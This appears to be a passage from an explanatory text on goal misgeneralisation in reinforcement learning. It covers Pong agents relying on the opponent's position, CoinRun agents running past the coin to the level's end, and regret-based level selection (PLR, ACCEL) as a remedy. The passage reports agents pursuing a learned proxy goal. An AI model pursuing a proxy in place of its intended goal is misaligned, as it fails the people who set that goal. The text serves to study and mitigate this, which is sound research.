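In the HackAtari scores for Pong, agents trained on the normal game scored 30.7 points less against the frozen opponent than agents trained on the frozen version, so an agent that relies on the shortcut loses about that many points per frozen game. The table shows what the average loss would be if a share of the training games had a frozen opponent.

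| Share of frozen games | Average loss per game |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.03 points |
| 1% | 0.3 points |
| 5% | 1.5 points |
| 10% | 3.1 points |

Pong scores vary enough that a loss of 0.3 would be hard to notice, but a loss of 3.1 would be much easier to see.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalize this calculation as a theorem. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that training ends with an average return within ε of the best possible. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 in each episode where the goals disagree, and so at most α on average. If α is no larger than ε, this agent counts as successfully trained.

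The theorem shows only that the shortcut can survive. Whether it does also depends on how easily the network picks up each cue, so no single share of contradicting examples is enough in every case. In the tool-use experiments, the shortcut disappeared when the share of tagged questions that contradicted the tag rose from 20% to 30%, while in some games a few per cent is enough.

### CoinRun

The best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with new levels. A program generates each level from a seed number, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. The agent starts at the far left, and its only reward comes from reaching a coin at the far right, behind obstacles and enemies. Touching an obstacle or enemy ends the level.

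*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper on goal misgeneralisation by Langosco and colleagues, describes agents trained with PPO on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps. When the coin was then placed at random, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level, collecting it only when it happened to be in their way.

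The 100,000 levels didn't prevent this because the coin was always at the end, even though terrain and enemies differed from level to level. α was therefore zero however many levels there were. The variety did teach the agents to handle obstacles, so they still did this well when they failed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that better skills could make the outcome worse if the agent uses them for the wrong goal.

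The end of the level provided several cues. In a further test, Koch and colleagues made the wall at the end permeable, and the agents ran through it in all 114 cases where they reached it. But the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, where the coin used to be. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to these values. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the value estimate depended on the wall.

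Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The larger the share, the less often the agents ignored the coin and went to the end. The paper plots these failure rates but doesn't give the numbers. A reader, adamShimi, commented on a post about the same experiments, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), estimating from the plot that moving the coin in 2% of levels cut the failures to about a third. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that 2% prevented goal misgeneralisation, which seems too strong if a third of the failures remained.

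The same reader noticed that agents trained with some randomly placed coins died or got stuck more often. As the reader suggested, this may be because the agents had learned that running right wasn't enough but weren't yet good at anything more complicated.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested an agent trained without any randomly placed coins. It collected the coin on 59.13% of 50,000 levels where the coin was placed randomly. A simple program that kept moving right, with random jumps, collected it 55.50% of the time. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding enemies. Success rates here are therefore hard to interpret without such a baseline.

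Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom work for Aligned AI, also tried to correct the agent using changed levels without rewards. Their algorithm compared images from 50 changed levels with images from training and produced two guesses about the goal: reaching the end of the level or reaching the coin. A person picked the right one by comparing two pictures. The agent then trained on changed levels for 100,000 steps, with the chosen guess as its reward, and collected the coin 71.70% of the time. An agent that pursued the average of both guesses, with no person choosing between them, collected it 65.42% of the time. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard to check. It also needs someone to supply levels in which the coin has moved.

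The training levels don't have to cover every position of the coin. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins placed at random within the last 20% of each level, the agents learned to find coins anywhere. If the coin is displaced even slightly, an agent that ignores it sometimes misses it, and a rule that handles small displacements may also handle large ones.

### Choosing levels by regret

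Mixing in random coins is easy once someone suspects that the coin's position matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a method that searches for the revealing levels without being told what the misleading cue is. It relies on regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level θ and the return that the agent's policy π achieves:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

The maximum is over all policies π′. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels, while minimax-regret training looks for the policy with the lowest regret on its worst level. An agent that follows the wrong cue loses only αC on average, but it loses C on any level where the cue misleads, however rare such levels are. A program that picks training levels with high regret therefore keeps choosing these levels until the agent stops following the cue.

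Picking the levels with the lowest return doesn't work, although it would be simpler, because it favours unsolvable levels. In some mazes, for example, walls cut the agent off from its goal, so every policy scores zero. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the program minimise return, in most runs about 80% of the levels it stored for one game were unsolvable, compared with 18% or less in the ordinary supply, and the agents learned almost nothing. Unsolvable levels have no regret, because even the best policy fails on them.

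The guarantee for minimax regret has a short proof. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of that, the agent loses at most ε on any level, and therefore at most ε on any mixture of levels it later meets. The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The set of possible levels includes some where the cue misleads, and the agent can train on them.
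- The reward is correct on those levels, even if they are unusual.
- The agent sees everything relevant about the level. Otherwise, the bound is weaker.
- Training really does find a policy close to the optimum, and the program really does find levels with high regret.

The last condition is the hard one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing algorithms, robust prioritised level replay (PLR) and ACCEL. PLR works as follows:

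1. Draw new levels from the ordinary supply, let the current agent play them, and estimate its regret on each. The agent doesn't learn from these games.
2. Keep the levels with the highest regret in a store of 4,096.
3. In about one cycle out of three, draw levels from the store, train the agent on them with PPO, and update the estimates.

After each round of training, ACCEL makes 12 small random edits to the levels just used, such as adding a wall or moving the starting point, and stores the edited levels that have high regret. PLR can only repeat a high-regret level, but ACCEL can produce many similar ones.

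Both need an estimate of the best possible return. One version uses the highest return that any earlier version of the agent achieved on the level. The other, an "oracle", computes the true maximum by finding the best route through the maze, which is possible only because the games are small.

The experiments used three maze games, each on a 13 by 13 grid. In *Cheese in the Corner*, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In *Cheese on a Dish*, the cheese usually lies on a dish. In *Keys and Chests*, the mouse earns rewards for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Keys are usually scarce, so collecting as many as possible works well, but it wastes time when there are ten keys and three chests. The share of training levels that exposed the wrong goal ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Almost all test levels exposed it.

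| Game | Wrong goal | Share needed by ordinary training | Result with regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the corner | About 10% | All versions succeeded at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | About 1% | Succeeded at shares where ordinary training failed |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | About 10% | ACCEL succeeded with the oracle but did worse than ordinary training without it |

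Below these shares, the agents trained in the ordinary way still played the usual levels well, but they had learned the wrong goal and reached the corner or the dish even when the cheese was elsewhere.

ACCEL with the oracle succeeded in all three games even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was revealing. A run of 200 million steps with 256 new levels per update uses about 1.56 million levels, so ordinary training would include only about 16 revealing ones. Finding and multiplying such rare levels is impressive, but the oracle solves each maze exactly, and nobody has such a solver for most tasks.

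Regret-based runs took about twice as long because the program also has to play levels it doesn't train on, but the extra time alone doesn't explain their advantage. In *Cheese on a Dish*, agents given ordinary training still misgeneralised after 1.5 billion steps at shares where most regret-based agents succeeded within 200 million. Longer training helped somewhat when the share was 1 in 1,000.

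The salience of the misleading cue also mattered. In the main experiments on *Cheese on a Dish*, the input showed the dish's position in six layers and the cheese's in one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues reduced the dish to one layer too, even ordinary training was fairly robust with a small share of revealing levels. Ordinary training needed more revealing levels as they used more layers for the dish, while regret-based agents did about equally well throughout. So a share that is sufficient in one game may be far too small in another where the misleading cue is easier to see.

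Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested some of the better agents on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in the cheese's position. They found isolated positions where an otherwise reliable agent failed.

### Why regret is hard to estimate

ACCEL fails in *Keys and Chests* because it underestimates the best possible return on some levels. An agent that collects too many keys seldom achieves a high return on levels with few chests, so the highest return seen so far is well below the true maximum. These levels therefore appear to have little regret, and ACCEL seldom selects them for training, even though the agent needs them to unlearn the shortcut.

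Two papers confirm that this is a general weakness. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) finds that current approximations of regret are not good enough to identify the hardest levels, particularly in large environments. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites evidence that regret estimates become noisy when rewards are rare. Neither paper studies goal misgeneralisation, so it is still unclear whether better estimates would fix the failure in *Keys and Chests*.

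Some researchers select levels by learnability instead. If p is the agent's success rate on a level, learnability is

p(1 − p)

Learnability, p(1 − p) for a success rate p, is highest for levels that the agent solves half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses this measure because two common substitutes for regret correlate poorly with it. For shortcuts, however, learnability could be a worse guide than regret. An agent that always goes to the corner and never finds cheese placed elsewhere has p = 0 on those levels, so the most revealing levels would score zero even though their regret would be high. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that ignores the coin still collects it on about 59% of changed levels. If its success rate on each level were close to that average, learnability would be 0.24, almost the maximum of 0.25. Abdel Sadek and colleagues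 note that nobody had tested learnability against goal misgeneralisation by 2025.

### Randomising images and simulators

Domain randomisation, the standard way of adding variety, draws each training level at random from a fixed distribution, for example by varying the textures, lighting or friction in a simulator. Image augmentation makes changes to the picture, such as shifting it or altering its colours, without changing the underlying game.

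Image augmentation and domain randomisation can both break a link between the right action and a superficial property. An agent that has played *Boxing* with boxers in many colours is less likely to fail when its own boxer turns red. But image augmentation can't break the *Pong* shortcut. Shifting the picture moves the ball and the opponent together, and changing the colours moves neither, so the opponent's position still predicts the ball's just as well. Domain randomisation can break this link only if it varies how the opponent moves.

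Varying the training environment can still leave a misleading correlation intact. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents to find a yellow line in mazes, randomising the layout, the size (from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells), the goal's position and the background textures. The goal was always a yellow line, so the agents never had to choose between its colour and its shape. Recolouring the line at random would make shape the reliable cue and treat colour as irrelevant. That is the right fix if the designer wants the agent to find lines, but not if the designer wants it to find yellow objects.

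In *Seeing is not Believing* (2023), Ding and colleagues tried to create the missing combinations from data. Their example is a self-driving car that encounters heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night, because people travel mostly by day. A policy might learn to respond to brightness instead of traffic and fail on a busy night. Most earlier robust reinforcement learning methods prepare an agent for noise or small disturbances of any kind, but random noise rarely produces heavy traffic at night.

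Their algorithm instead takes a recorded state and replaces one variable, such as brightness, with its value from another recorded state. A learned causal model predicts the next state and the reward for the new combination, and the agent trains on these predictions too. The algorithm outperformed the methods they compared it with on eight driving and robot-arm tasks.

In Pong, such swaps would put the opponent in places unrelated to the ball, much as freezing it does. However, the method needs observations already divided into meaningful variables, and its model has to predict correctly what happens in combinations that never occurred. If the model has learned that the ball's return depends on the opponent's position, the agent will learn the same mistake from the swapped examples.

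### Robots that learn by imitation

Varied data matter in the same way when an agent learns without rewards. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied robot policies that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, has over a million episodes, but different teams recorded its parts in different places. Xing and colleagues analysed 27 of these parts and found little variety within each one and little visual overlap between them.

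A policy can use the background to recognise which part of the training data a scene resembles, and perform a task from that part. In a simulator, three policies instructed to put a spoon on a towel consistently picked up a Coke can, a task from another part of the data. In an experiment with a real robot, the training data always paired one instruction with one camera angle and a second instruction with another. When the researchers gave the second instruction with the camera at the first angle, the robot carried out the first instruction.

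Xing and colleagues measure the link between task and viewpoint by their normalised mutual information, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. For two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints, it is

4 / (D + 4)

D is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within each dataset, summed over the datasets and measured in bits of entropy. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, D is 0 and the result is 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, D is 8 and the result falls to 0.33.

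However, the viewpoint still identifies which dataset a scene comes from, which rules out half of the tasks. Variety within the datasets makes this information less useful, because the policy has to use the instruction to choose among the remaining four tasks. Only overlap between the datasets can remove the information. Xing and colleagues therefore recommend both variety and overlap, and report that carefully chosen augmentation reduces shortcuts when collecting new data is impractical.

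### The range of possible variations

Regret-based training can find a misleading cue that nobody suspected, but only if the generator can produce levels that reveal it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set the share of revealing levels among those initially generated to zero. The search could not find any revealing levels when edits had to leave the cheese in place. ACCEL prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal when edits could move the cheese, but someone had to choose to allow those edits.

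Likewise, a program could search any number of starting positions in normal Pong without finding one in which the opponent stays away from the ball for long. The search would first need to be able to change the opponent's behaviour, which JAXtari, by Delfosse and colleagues, makes easy. A search over opponents could then reveal that agents struggle against a frozen one, provided that whoever defined the search had allowed the opponent to stop moving.
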